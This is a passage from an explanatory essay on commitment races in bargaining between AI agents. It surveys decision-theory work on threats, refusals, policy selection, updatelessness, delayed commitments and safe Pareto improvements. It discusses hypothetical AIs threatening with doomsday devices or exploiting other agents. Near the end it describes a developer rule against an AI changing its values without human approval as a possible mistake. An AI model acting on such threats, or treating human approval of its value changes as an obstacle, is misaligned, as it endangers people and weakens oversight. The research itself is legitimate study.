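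She has given up about 85% of what yielding would have brought her, compared with 17% when Ben demanded $6 out of $10, because a crash is far worse for her than a failed deal. If a crash is worth −*c* to each driver, she has to go straight with probability just over 1/(3 + *c*), and her expected payoff is about 2/(3 + *c*). With a crash worth −100, she needs to go straight less than once in a hundred encounters, but her average payoff is only 0.02.

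These averages also include cases in which Ann must knowingly choose the worse outcome. She might decide by rolling a thirteen-sided die and going straight if it shows a one. When it does, she knows that Ben won't swerve. She can still swerve and get 1, but the rule requires her to go straight and get −10. The rule deters Ben only if he expects her to follow it even then. Whether a rational agent could follow it is an older question in philosophy.

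### Parfit's slave and the coconut

Derek Parfit, after whom the hitchhiker problem is named, discussed a similar case in 1984, first distinguishing threats from warnings. Saying that you will do something unless you get your way is a threat if doing it would be worse for both sides, and a warning if it would be worse only for the other side. A landlord who says he will evict a tenant for not paying is usually giving a warning, since he can let the room to somebody else. Only threats raise the present problem, because a warning can be believed without a commitment.

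Parfit then imagines that everyone is transparent, so nobody can hide what they are disposed to do, and that nobody knowingly does what will be worse for them. In such a world, a person can gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out threats even at his own expense. Everyone will believe his threats and give in to them. He might make threats only to defend himself, but he could also use them to demand the largest share of whatever people produce together.

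At worst, a threat-fulfiller could enslave people. Parfit describes two people on a desert island, one of whom becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could destroy the island. By threatening to set it off, he forces the other to work for him. Killing him would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he must keep the slave's life worth living, since otherwise the slave would have nothing to lose by refusing.

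The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats even when he knows that this will be worse for him. The master can see the change, and further threats would only bring about his own death, so he stops making them. Parfit thinks it is rational for the slave to change in this way because the risk is small and the gain is very large.

Then, by bad luck, the master forgets for a moment that the slave has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, as he is now disposed to do, and both die.

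Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. The man who refused the coconut brought disaster on himself and helped nobody. It had been in his interest to believe that ignoring threats is always rational, but that doesn't make the belief true. If a theory implied that people should make themselves believe that the Earth was flat, that would not be evidence about the Earth's shape.

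The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view, that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) recalls that Gauthier at first accepted that refusing to hand over the coconut would be rational. Gauthier later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. A threat-ignorer whose disposition is about to get him killed would normally fail this test, so he could rationally hand over the coconut.

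Parfit changes the story to show that this is not enough. In the new version, the disposition once saved the man's life, so it has benefited him on balance, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If he gave up a coconut now, he would be free within the hour, but the revised view still implies that he should refuse and die. Gauthier could avoid this result by asking whether the disposition benefits the agent at the time of acting, but then he could no longer say that it is rational to keep every promise, since people sometimes gain by secretly breaking one.

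The disagreement affects whether refusing is itself a move in the race. If Parfit is right, Ann cannot rationally go straight once the die has come up one. To deter Ben, she must first turn herself into someone who will go straight anyway, and that commitment works only if she makes it before Ben has finally settled on his own. The slave was lucky that his master had to decide each day whether to threaten him and had not thought of threatening to punish the change of disposition itself. If the master had made that threat, the slave would have changed too late.

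Yudkowsky's agents need no such preparation. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky considers logical decision theories, under which an agent takes into account that others may have reasoned about how it would respond. An agent that follows an updateless version of such a theory does this even after the offer has arrived, just as it would pay Omega after the coin has landed. It refuses because refusing is part of the policy that does best overall, so it gains nothing by adopting the policy early. Parfit's objection still applies, since the agent knowingly chooses a worse result in the case at hand. But an agent that does choose this way can refuse without having committed first.

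Kokotajlo accepts much of this. An agent that turns down $4 because the demand was unfair is not a consequentialist in the narrow sense used in *The Commitment Races problem*. He agrees that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably cope, but he worries more that people will build AIs that do not. Dai doubts that anyone knows a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky has described what an agent should do in particular games, but Dai doesn't see how to turn that into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agrees that he has not derived the rule from first principles, and says he was describing properties a solution ought to have.

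### Opponents who do not adjust

Part of Yudkowsky's optimism comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Yudkowsky doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew each other to be rational would be stuck with mutual defection, and he developed a decision theory to find a way for them to avoid it. He recommends being equally suspicious of the claim that whoever commits first must get $9.

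DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that bargaining is a different problem from the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players agree on the outcome they would like to reach, and each can write a program that cooperates if the other's program will do the same. In a bargain, they disagree about which outcome to reach. Ann can use a program to make her behaviour depend on Ben's, but that doesn't settle which division they should aim for.

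DiGiovanni's main objection is that Ben may not best-respond to Ann's refusal rule. The rule protects her from losses if nearly everyone adopts it with the same idea of fairness, or if Ben predicts her policy and best-responds to it. But Ann avoids best-responding to Ben because he would exploit her if she did, and she should not be extremely confident that he hasn't reasoned the same way. He may have expected many agents to accept a high demand if nothing could shift it, and so committed to one without looking at her policy. If she then refuses, his commitment turns out badly, but it may have been a good bet when he made it.

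Ann could hope that capable agents all reason alike, so that if she decides to be fair, they do too. The 2023 essay gives several reasons to doubt this. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and a method that worked well against one population may work poorly against another.

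We can work out how common such opponents can be before Ann's policy leaves her worse off. Suppose a share *u* of the drivers she meets have committed to going straight regardless of what she would do. The others predict her policy and commit only if they would gain from it. Ann can't tell the two groups apart.

- If her policy is always to yield, all of them commit, and she gets 1.
- If she refuses just often enough, she gets about 0.15 from the drivers she cannot influence and 2 from the others.

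Refusing is better for her if *u* is below 13/24, or about 54%. Making the crash worse for both drivers lowers this threshold only slightly, and never below one half, because Ann can then deter the others with fewer refusals. In the $10 game, if every unfair opponent demands $9, refusing is better for her unless more than about 90% of them are beyond her influence. So the rule does not require everyone else to be sensible, but Ann still loses from the conflict with opponents she does not influence, which is the kind of conflict that a commitment race threatens to produce.

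Ben may have trouble telling agents apart too, which weakens the deterrent. Under Ann's rule, demanding $9 earns him $4.97 on average, three cents less than a fair division would. If one agent in a hundred accepts any offer and he can't tell which, he does better on average by demanding $9 from everybody. Yudkowsky discusses a milder version, in which Ann accepts $3 with probability 70%, but more than one agent in fourteen is a "dove" who accepts it with probability 90%. Ben should then offer $3.

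Ann can respond by refusing more often. If a tenth of the population accepts anything, the rest can make a demand for $9 unprofitable by accepting it at most 51% of the time. But if more than five ninths of the population accepts anything, demanding $9 is profitable even if all the others always refuse. A refuser is safest when Ben can recognise her, or when enough others refuse too.

People in laboratory versions of the game refuse low offers more often than Yudkowsky's formula requires. In one study he cites, they accepted an offer of $4 in 79% of cases, $3 in 45% and $1 in 20%. A proposer who offered $3 would therefore keep $3.15 on average, compared with $4.80 from an even split. Yudkowsky suggests that refusing this often may make sense in a population with many doves. These results show that a population can make unfair offers less profitable than even splits without anyone computing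 optimal probabilities, although the players grew up with similar ideas about an even split.

Competition might also spread the habit of refusing to reward early commitments. A reader of DiGiovanni's 2023 essay argued that agents without this habit would lose resources to agents with it. DiGiovanni replied that selection favours agents whose habits lead others to treat them better. If Ben fixes his demand before seeing any sign of Ann's policy, the policy gives her no advantage in that encounter.

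An earlier proposal by Yudkowsky, which the 2023 essay also discusses, has a related problem. Each side starts from the outcome it considers fair and lists a series of fallback deals. Each step down the list is worse for the side that wrote it and slightly worse for the other side, so neither can gain by overstating its fair share. If the two lists meet, the parties avoid a fight. DiGiovanni asks whether both would agree to take part. A hostile AI may be confident that a friendly one will back down, and may expect it to demand more once the procedure has made disagreement less dangerous. The hostile AI then has a reason to refuse, unless the friendly one can prove that it would have made the same demands without the procedure.

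### Penalising the other side's idea of fairness

Martín Soto, another critic of Yudkowsky's position, argues that Ben can use Ann's method against her at a higher level. Ann penalises demands that depart from her standard of fairness. Ben could look at her standard and penalise her for holding it.

Suppose Ben believes he should get $6 and Ann $4. If she insists on an even split, he lets the deal go through with probability just under 4/5. She then expects slightly less than the $4 she would get by adopting his standard. Ann's rule gives Ben a reason to accept $5, and his gives her a reason to accept $4. Each is a good policy if the other side best-responds to it. Soto thinks every bargainer has to trade off shaping the other's incentives against adapting to the incentives the other has created, and that the choice depends on which of the two seems more likely to adapt.

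Yudkowsky denies that superintelligent agents would play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and the higher level gets $9. He expects them to reason in a way that gives nobody an incentive to outdo them and leaves them no wish to outdo others. If an opponent did play such a game, Ann would refuse every offer below $9, and no level the opponent picked would change that.

Soto grants that a superintelligence could adopt this attitude, but asks why most would. The principle that nobody should gain by being more sophisticated is itself a standard of fairness, though a more abstract one than an even split. An AI early in its development might instead believe that most others are simulating it and will adapt to what they find, which would give it a reason to be stubborn. It might keep this belief because revising it would mean learning about agents whose commitments could influence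 it. Soto also points out that Ann loses money too when she refuses an opponent, even if she may say he has only himself to blame.

Neither reply shows that Yudkowsky's agents would do badly among themselves. If most capable agents shared the abstract principle and had similar ideas of a fair division, few would make extreme demands, and the agents would lose only a fraction of the gains to their remaining disagreements. It is still unclear how they would come to share the principle and the ideas of fairness without first learning about each other. An even split is an obvious standard when two strangers divide $10, but it is much less obvious what counts as an even split between two AIs that want different things and have contributed different amounts.

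### Whether refusal can deter a simpler mind

Refusing to pay will not change what a program does if it consists of little more than a demand for $9. Refusal is supposed to work because the other side predicts it, and such a program makes no predictions.

Yudkowsky answers that Ann should consider how the program came to exist. A farmer whose field yields an unfairly small crop should still harvest it, since nobody designed the field to exploit him. But if somebody designed the program to demand $9, Ann should give in at most 55% of the time. Otherwise any agent that could modify itself would have a reason to become such a program before meeting her.

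People seem to make a similar distinction. In the laboratory game, players are much more willing to accept $2 if they know the rules did not allow the proposer to offer more. They receive the same amount in both cases, so they must be responding to the proposer's choice.

A reader of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* defended the same view for agents that turn themselves into "rocks with ultimatums". Ann refuses the rock's demand to punish the earlier decision to become a rock, even though the rock can no longer decide anything. An agent might try to hide its past so that she takes it for an ordinary rock. This would work only while the trick was rare, because if most rocks that made demands had once been agents, Ann would learn to suspect them all.

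The post's author came to think that this account might be better than the original, but saw that it relies on the strong assumption that Ann's refusal influences a decision by an agent that may be much simpler than she is and unable to simulate her. The author suggested that a complicated mind's decisions may rest on simpler steps, some of which a simple mind could anticipate.

This is plausible in some cases. Ekman predicted the hitchhiker from general experience of faces, without a copy of his mind. Similarly, someone who writes a crude bargaining program may never have heard of Ann but may know that people usually turn down insulting offers. Refusal can even influence agents that have no foresight. If stubborn programs earn less than fair ones, their owners may stop using them, and a learning system may stop acting stubbornly. In all these cases, the deterrent comes from how agents like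 Ann generally behave, and her own refusal adds only a little.

Refusal is least effective against an agent that committed in the first moments of its reasoning, before it had learned how others respond to demands. Kokotajlo's argument predicts such agents. Ann gains nothing by refusing one unless her refusal influences others. But the agent also needed a reason to commit. In Chicken, it had to be more than 11/12 confident that she would yield, and an agent that knows almost nothing about others has little basis for that confidence. An unsophisticated agent is more likely to be dangerous if it developed among opponents who yielded.

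If Ann tries to avoid the loss by yielding only to agents that could not have foreseen her refusal, she brings back the exception that rewards agents for committing in ignorance. She would also have to judge correctly what each opponent could foresee, and cunning opponents would have a reason to hide their foresight.

### What Ann has to believe about Ben

DiGiovanni is as wary of two other slogans as of the one about moving first: that a bargainer does not want to be exploited, and that he wants to punish unfair demands. Either slogan may describe a sound policy, but that depends on what the bargainer expects to happen if he refuses a demand, and why he expects it.

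The debate has therefore shifted to what real agents are likely to believe about one another, and away from whether a perfectly rational agent would yield. Kokotajlo has become fairly optimistic about this. He argues that most agents, whether evolved or trained, will have picked up some defences against exploitation before they think about commitment races. The more such agents there are, the less a bully gains, because it will waste resources and may provoke others to unite against it. Kokotajlo still treats the problem as a high priority. DiGiovanni suspects that only an agent with unusual values and little to lose would commit to an extreme demand.

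Refusing an opponent who has little to lose is particularly damaging. Suppose a crash is worth −10 to Ann but only −1 to Ben. To make his commitment unprofitable, she has to go straight slightly more than a quarter of the time, instead of once in thirteen encounters. Her average payoff against him is then about −1.75, compared with 1 if she always yields. Against a population of opponents like Ben, refusing is the better policy only if fewer than about 27% of them have committed without regard to what she would do.

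## The case for settling early how later knowledge will be used

Refusing committed drivers helps Ann only if enough of the drivers she meets would respond to her refusals. She can't estimate how many would without thinking about them, and if Kokotajlo is right, she should avoid that kind of thinking until she has committed. Some theorists believe she can avoid this problem by committing to a policy instead of an action. She picks the policy early and then thinks for as long as she likes. Her later thoughts can change what she does, but only in ways the policy allows.

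### Agent simulates predictor

The idea grew out of a variant of Newcomb's problem in which an agent loses money because it can compute too much. In the original problem, an agent can take either the second of two boxes or both. The first box contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is reliable, agents who take only the second box leave with $1,000,000 and agents who take both leave with $1,000.

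Gary Drescher asked what happens if the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. Such an agent can repeat the predictor's calculation and learn the guess before it chooses. Once it treats the guess as fixed, it takes both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more whatever the guess was. The predictor can't simulate the agent step by step, but it can work out by general reasoning that an agent of this kind will take both boxes, so it leaves the second one empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a cruder agent that takes only the second box without investigating gets $1,000,000.

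Ben is in a similar position when he swerves after running Ann's program, since the program may go straight only because drivers like him reliably give way.

A weak predictor can foresee what a stronger agent will do. In one formal version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can search through more proofs, but the predictor has stronger axioms, which let it prove that the agent's axioms never lead to a false conclusion. The agent can check every step of the predictor's search and so learn its guess, but it can't prove that the predictor's conclusions are true. It would take both boxes whether the second one was full or empty. The predictor proves this and leaves the second box empty. If the two swap methods, the agent can prove that the predictor is right about it, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The extra computing power harms the agent only when it learns the guess without seeing how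 the guess depends on its own choice.

### Policy selection

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposed that the agent decide how to respond to the guess before working the guess out. His algorithm uses a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a market in which, if a statement has a probability of 50%, traders can buy or sell a share in it for 50 cents, and the share pays a dollar if the statement is true. Traders who spot a pattern in the errors make money and push the prices towards better values. The prices become reliable in the long run, but early ones may be almost arbitrary.

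An agent that has time to run the inductor for *n* steps proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor for a much shorter time, f(*n*), which might be the logarithm of *n*.
2. It uses these early beliefs to estimate the expected payoff of each policy on a list. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an action.
3. It selects the policy with the highest estimate, except that it occasionally picks one at random to learn how well it does.
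4. It runs the inductor up to time *n*, gives the resulting beliefs to the policy, and performs the action that comes out.

The agent picks the policy *p* that maximises E(*U* | *p*), where *U* is its payoff and the expectation uses the beliefs at time f(*n*). It then performs the action *p*(*P*ₙ), where *P*ₙ is the beliefs at time *n*. The early inductor may be too primitive to have beliefs about the particular problem, so it estimates how a policy would do across all the problems for which f gives the same value. The policy deals with the particulars later.

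In Drescher's puzzle, the predictor can also run a logical inductor, for longer than f(*n*) but for less than *n*, so it can reproduce the agent's choice of policy and respond to it. At time f(*n*) the agent doesn't yet know the predictor's guess, but it can see that the guess will depend on its policy, so it selects a policy of taking one box. Later it computes the guess, finds that the second box is full, and still leaves the $1,000 behind.

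An agent can slightly exploit a predictor that uses a fixed threshold. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box, the best policy is to take one box with a probability just above 95% and both boxes otherwise. This earns less than $50 more on average than always taking one box. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the agent does best to take one box every time.

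An agent that follows the same procedure also pays Omega in the bet on a digit of pi, provided the digit is too hard to calculate by time f(*n*). Demski also describes an agent whose creator examined its code and ran it only because it would predictably plant flowers. The agent finds planting a nuisance but prefers it to never having existed. Once it knows that it exists, it has no further reason to plant the flowers, so it will plant them only if it selected its policy before it could infer its own existence.

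Stuart Armstrong asked why the agent shouldn't simply look for such problems at the start and decide then to ignore the troublesome knowledge. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise the problems. He also pointed out that a policy can prescribe a different response to each thing the agent learns, so the choice isn't just between using knowledge and ignoring it.

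### Choosing the moment

The agent has to choose f so that it selects its policy when the inductor's beliefs are already sensible but don't yet include the knowledge that would take away the agent's influence. Nothing guarantees that such a moment exists. If f grows more slowly, the agent eventually handles more of these problems correctly, but it takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. To pay Omega in a bet on an easily calculated digit, it would have to choose its policy while it still took some very odd possibilities seriously. Demski's results describe only what happens as *n* grows without limit, and he called policy selection "just a dirty trick" because it gives no principle for choosing f.

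The choice of policy is also permanent. The chosen policy may be sophisticated enough to detect that another policy would do better and to copy it, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

No choice of f helps with another puzzle, Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of its random experiments, and otherwise lets the agent cross. Staying put is worth 5, a safe crossing 10 and an explosion 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, this circular argument yields an actual proof that crossing leads to an explosion. From then on the agent crosses only as an experiment, and the bridge blows up every time. A smaller f only delays the discovery of the proof. Demski had only sketched the argument, and the AI researcher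 Paul Christiano doubted that it was valid.

In 2011, Dai's *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* had already described an agent that chooses the moment for itself. UDT stands for updateless decision theory. Two agents, A and B, play the prisoner's dilemma once. A must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps, while B has a number of steps too large to write in ordinary notation. B is likely to simulate A while working out the consequences of its own options. It then takes A's choice as given and defects.

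Dai's solution is for A to rewrite itself as a program, K, that cooperates only if both original agents turn themselves into K within a time limit. If B still simulates A and discovers that A has become K, B can prove that A will defect unless B becomes K too, so B does best to become K and cooperate.

An agent running UDT2 chooses what program to become and how long to think first. It pauses at intervals to compare the programs it could become, one of which keeps thinking until the next pause. Demski's policy selection is similar. It fixes f, which sets how long the agent thinks before choosing a policy, but the agent can choose a policy of waiting. Policy selection also has the advantage of being precisely defined. UDT2 will stop too soon unless its early beliefs are good enough to reflect how poor they are, and logical induction offers essentially no guarantees about beliefs after a short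 time. Dai was no longer very happy with UDT2 when reposting it.

In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) describes trying to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. Diffractor distinguishes observations an agent could plan for in advance from those it couldn't or didn't plan for. A real agent constantly meets the second kind, and with no plan to look up, it has to work out what its earlier self would have wanted.

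Under UDT1.01, the later agent puts the question to its earlier self, which gets a little extra time to think, in proportion to the length of the question. The earlier self might get 12 units of time for a bet on the trillionth digit of pi and 15 for one on the quadrillionth. Neither is nearly enough to calculate the digit, so the agent still pays Omega. But if Omega bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the earlier self sees the answer almost at once and refuses to pay. This is a reasonable way to separate calculations that the agent should treat as uncertain from those that it shouldn't. It also helps a powerful agent cooperate with a simple one that trusts only decisions made by quick, simple reasoning.

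The drawback of settling early is that the earlier self's opinions about very distant questions may be worthless, and it could lock in terrible decisions based on them. UDT1.01 therefore limits how much influence the earlier self can claim over later choices. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the score of an action includes its effects on the future, on the past and on other branches of events. The score also includes a correction for mistakes the earlier self expects the later self to make by overlooking the special power of early commitments.

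All these proposals do best when only one agent uses them. Suppose Ann selects her policy after 20 steps of reasoning and Ben selects his after 15. Ben can choose to go straight whatever happens, and Ann may have learned this by her twentieth step. If so, she selects a policy of swerving for him. Both drivers can see the advantage of choosing earlier, so each has a reason to choose before the other.

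Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) describes the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A single agent never loses by deciding early, since it can always decide to wait. Two such agents have to choose entire policies, which is harder than choosing actions, and they have less time to do it. They also can't assume they share a prior, because neither has yet learned what the other believes. Choosing a policy early is therefore a good way to deal with Omega, but it leaves the race largely unchanged.

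### Whether an agent can learn everything and then choose what to use

The timing matters because Ann can't safely learn all she can and then disregard whatever weakens her position. Ben could still influence what she disregards, unless she decides that without using what she has learned. Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that every procedure for deciding which knowledge to use faces this dilemma.

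An enormous range of agents lies between one that updates on everything and one that updates on nothing. Soto and Demski built a framework with logical inductors, hoping to reconcile the benefits of learning with those of influence, but were left with a free parameter: what exactly to update on.

The parameter would be easy to set if an agent knew in advance when each piece of knowledge would be useful. Suppose the only use for the trillionth digit of pi were to answer a question on a television quiz. The agent could commit to calculating the digit if the host asks for it and to forgetting it right after. It would win the quiz and still be willing to pay Omega. But agents usually can't list the situations they will face, or even the things they might learn.

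Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested adding a layer to Demski's algorithm. A very early inductor would decide how to use a slightly later one, which would decide how to use the final beliefs. Soto replied that each layer gives more protection against harmful knowledge but also more power to a very early and very ignorant decision-maker. To set the parameter correctly in every case, an agent would already have to know which knowledge it wanted to act on. It could find this out by thinking hard, but by then it would have updated on everything, or it could happen to start with the right prior.

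Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updateless agents because he does not see updatelessness as a refusal to learn or a fear of information. An updateless agent responds to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted, so it has no reason to remain ignorant unless another agent would punish it specifically for having learned something. Yudkowsky thinks the punishing agent should lose by doing so.

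Soto accepted that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and admitted to having caricatured it as "scared" for the sake of illustration. The trade-off concerns whether the agent's actions should depend on what it learns. We can see this with Ann. Suppose Ben will either predict her policy perfectly and best-respond to it, or go straight regardless, with probability *p*. Leaving aside the occasional refusals that Yudkowsky recommends, she has two sensible policies:

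- Always going straight is worth 3(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 3 − 13*p*, because the Ben who predicts her swerves and the other one crashes into her.
- Going straight unless Ben does is worth 1, because both kinds of Ben go straight and she swerves.

The first policy is better if *p* is below 2/13, or about 15%. Under that policy, Ann gains nothing by avoiding the news that Ben has committed, since she will go straight either way. Under the second policy, she needs the news to avoid a crash. Yudkowsky is therefore right that ignorance doesn't solve the problem. But Ann's choice between the policies still depends on *p*. She may be badly wrong if she relies on her first guess, but if she studies Ben to improve it, he may be able to gain by looking like a driver who goes straight regardless.

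Soto thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness. It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better. Agents that commit fully to an early prior may do very well in a few cases and disastrously in others, while agents that keep updating avoid such disasters but may lose most of their resources to others who exploit them.

### Correcting a prior that left something out

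A prior can also be bad because it omits a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers an agent that commits to a policy and later thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to it. An agent in a commitment race is especially likely to have this problem because it commits after so little thought.

Suppose it has never occurred to Ann that Ben might go straight regardless of her policy. She expects him to predict her and swerve, so she adopts the policy of always going straight. Then she sees him going straight, and the possibility occurs to her. A closed-minded updateless agent would ignore it and crash, while an open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of this possibility, and follows the policy that would have been best from that prior.

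Ann asks how likely drivers like Ben were before she saw anything, whereas ordinary updating would have her swerve because she now knows Ben is going straight. If she thinks the right probability was 50%, always going straight was worth −3.5, and she swerves. If she thinks it was 5%, always going straight was worth 2.35, and she does so even though she knows Ben will too. Macé and colleagues use slightly different payoffs, with which she swerves if the probability is above 10%.

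If Ann is open-minded, a Ben who does predict her may be able to exploit her by going straight to make her think of stubborn drivers. If swerving is then best by her corrected prior, he gets 3 and she gets 1, although he would have swerved for a closed-minded Ann. She could protect herself by ignoring new possibilities whenever considering them would let somebody exploit her. But then she would also crash into drivers who really are stubborn, even if she now believes they were common all along. Macé and colleagues prove that no agent can always do what is best by its corrected prior and also always avoid such exploitation. They prefer an agent that follows its corrected prior, even though it can be exploited.

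A reader suggested that Ann could include a catch-all hypothesis from the start, to cover anything she hadn't thought of. In reply, the forum version of *Open-minded updatelessness* grants that this would reduce the risk of bad commitments. But once she thinks of a specific kind of driver, she still has to choose whether to act on her less aware self's judgment or on her corrected prior.

Demski later defended the approach in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Soto thinks it doesn't remove the trade-off and mainly helps identify partial commitments that look safe given what we know now. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set its corrected prior and how the approach applies to logical uncertainty. They also list reasons why an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. For example, others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more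 effective commitment, so an agent that accepts this reason is in a commitment race again.

### Postponing thoughts about adversaries

Kokotajlo suggests that an agent decide early on the order in which it will consider topics. It would keep running its logical inductor and study commitment races and cooperation in general, but avoid thinking in detail about what potentially hostile agents might do. It would turn to its actual opponents only after it had adopted a bargaining strategy with good properties. He thinks things may mostly work out if agents are smart enough to do this before they stumble on too much information about each other.

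This is less demanding than choosing a complete policy, because the agent only has to decide which subjects to leave until later. It resembles closing a channel through which threats might arrive, except that the agent postpones thoughts instead of blocking messages. The agent also avoids the worst feature of a hasty commitment, because before it chooses a strategy, it may learn that two reasonable ideas of fairness can clash.

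The plan relies on the agent recognising a dangerous subject before thinking about it. Yet an agent can learn a good deal about its opponents from general game theory alone. Ann reasoned her way towards an early commitment in four steps, using only the facts that Ben was playing Chicken and wanted to win. Soto thinks it possible but quite uncertain that some areas of thought are usually safe and that advanced agents would notice this in time. Soto also mentions unpublished results by Diffractor on updateless policies that are fairly easy to compute and eventually do well. The results assume that there isn't too much knowledge that an agent is better off without.

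Kokotajlo also imagines an agent with a built-in rule against letting others exploit it. The agent could revise the rule as it reflected, but it would apply the current version to its own reflections, so an opponent couldn't easily persuade it to drop the rule. DiGiovanni replies that this rule, like Yudkowsky's refusals, protects the agent only against opponents who adapt to it.

### A delay before commitments bind

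Agents that can communicate might instead change how commitments work. Under a proposal called the boomerang protocol, they would make their commitments through a shared system that records the time of each one, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body. The system would enforce three main rules:

- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and the agent that made it can withdraw it at the end of the delay.
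- Each agent submits its final decision in encoded form before the delay ends and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which gives the agent a reason to keep it secret.
- An agent's final decision can depend on that of another agent only if the other's commitment becomes binding first.

Suppose the delay is one minute. After one second, Ann commits to going straight. Ben does the same a second later, before he hears about her commitment. In ordinary Chicken they would crash, but under the protocol both have most of a minute to find out what has happened. Ben submits a decision to withdraw if Ann doesn't, and Ann submits a decision to stand firm. When they reveal their decisions, Ben's commitment lapses and he swerves. Ann gets 3 and Ben gets 1, instead of −10 each.

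A fourth rule would let the agents improve on this outcome. In the protocol's worked example, the driver who swerves loses 20 because he ruins his paintwork, and the other driver gains 10. During the delay, he proposes that they both stop, and offers to publicly declare her the braver driver and pay her 1. He then loses only 1, and she gains 11. Under the fourth rule, she can make her withdrawal conditional on his carrying out the offer, even though his new commitment becomes binding after hers.

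The delay also helps agents discover conflicts, since two commitments may be incompatible in ways that neither side noticed. But Ann still gets 3 for being a second faster, so agents would still race to register their commitments. They would race only once, at the beginning, and the loser would usually have time to give way. Ben might still stand firm because he hopes Ann will back down, or because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness in later encounters.

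Agents could also evade the rules. Ben could announce his decision and pay a trusted intermediary to encode and submit it for him. If the intermediary never reveals the code, nobody can cancel the commitment, yet everyone believes the announcement. He could also commit through a different system that has no delay. The protocol therefore works only if nearly everyone uses the same system and penalises those who don't. Agents that are already good at making ruthless commitments would have reason to oppose it.

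### Making a clash less costly

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer took a different approach in 2022, introducing safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents keep their original demands and agree only to make failing to reach a deal less destructive, so they don't have to agree on what is fair.

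In the research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share whatever happens. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each could add a clause saying that if their demands clash, they will fight for control without doomsday devices. The clause would apply only if the other AI had a similar one. Neither would have to lower its demand, and if the demands did clash, both would be better off than without the clauses.

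An agent can also give its successor a surrogate goal, a new thing that the successor values slightly more than what the agent originally valued. The successor is just as likely to give in to threats against the new thing as to threats against the original one, so a threatener does slightly better by threatening the new thing. If the threatener carries out the threat, it destroys something the original agent didn't value.

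These commitments concern how to use later knowledge, because the agent decides in advance what it will do if it learns that the demands are incompatible. They are easier to make in ignorance than demands are, since the agent doesn't need to know who will yield. But making a clash less harmful can make agents bolder. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied how far such improvements can reduce the harm from conflict, and found conditions under which no agent does worse than if it had given in completely. In Chicken, each driver would then get a payoff of at least 1, even if both had committed to going straight.

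Suppose that a clash is now worth 1 to each of them. If the probability that Ben is responsive is *r*, committing is worth 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r* to Ann, and waiting is still worth 1 + *r*. She should commit if there is any chance that Ben will yield, whereas before she had to be 92% sure. If Ben reasons likewise, both commit and get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would have got by waiting. A payoff of 1 is far better than −10, but an agent might refuse to take part because of this loss if it expects the other to raise its demands.

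One possible safeguard is for each agent to demand what it would have demanded if the other had refused to take part. A stricter one is for it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other would refuse. DiGiovanni considers it an open question which safeguard is necessary. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other takes part satisfies the first safeguard, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% after foreseeing a refusal.

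The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists two further obstacles. An agent may worry about how its willingness to take part affects how aggressive the other is, and the agents may favour different improvements, which gives them something new to bargain over. The 2025 paper gives conditions under which agents would overcome such obstacles and choose the same improvement. It assumes that they commit independently of each other, that each can verify how the other would have behaved in other circumstances, and that an agent doesn't expect those who refuse to take part to bargain harder against those who agree. DiGiovanni suspects that the first assumption isn't essential, but hasn't yet checked this precisely for cases in which one agent hopes to influence the other by committing first.

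DiGiovanni expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but isn't overwhelmingly confident, because an early mistake could rule them out. For instance, developers might forbid an AI from ever changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. A crude commitment made in a race could also rule out surrogate goals, since they may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. An agent that fixes its demand in the first moments of its reasoning may therefore be too late to adopt one.

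## Whether reasoning has an order when each agent models the other

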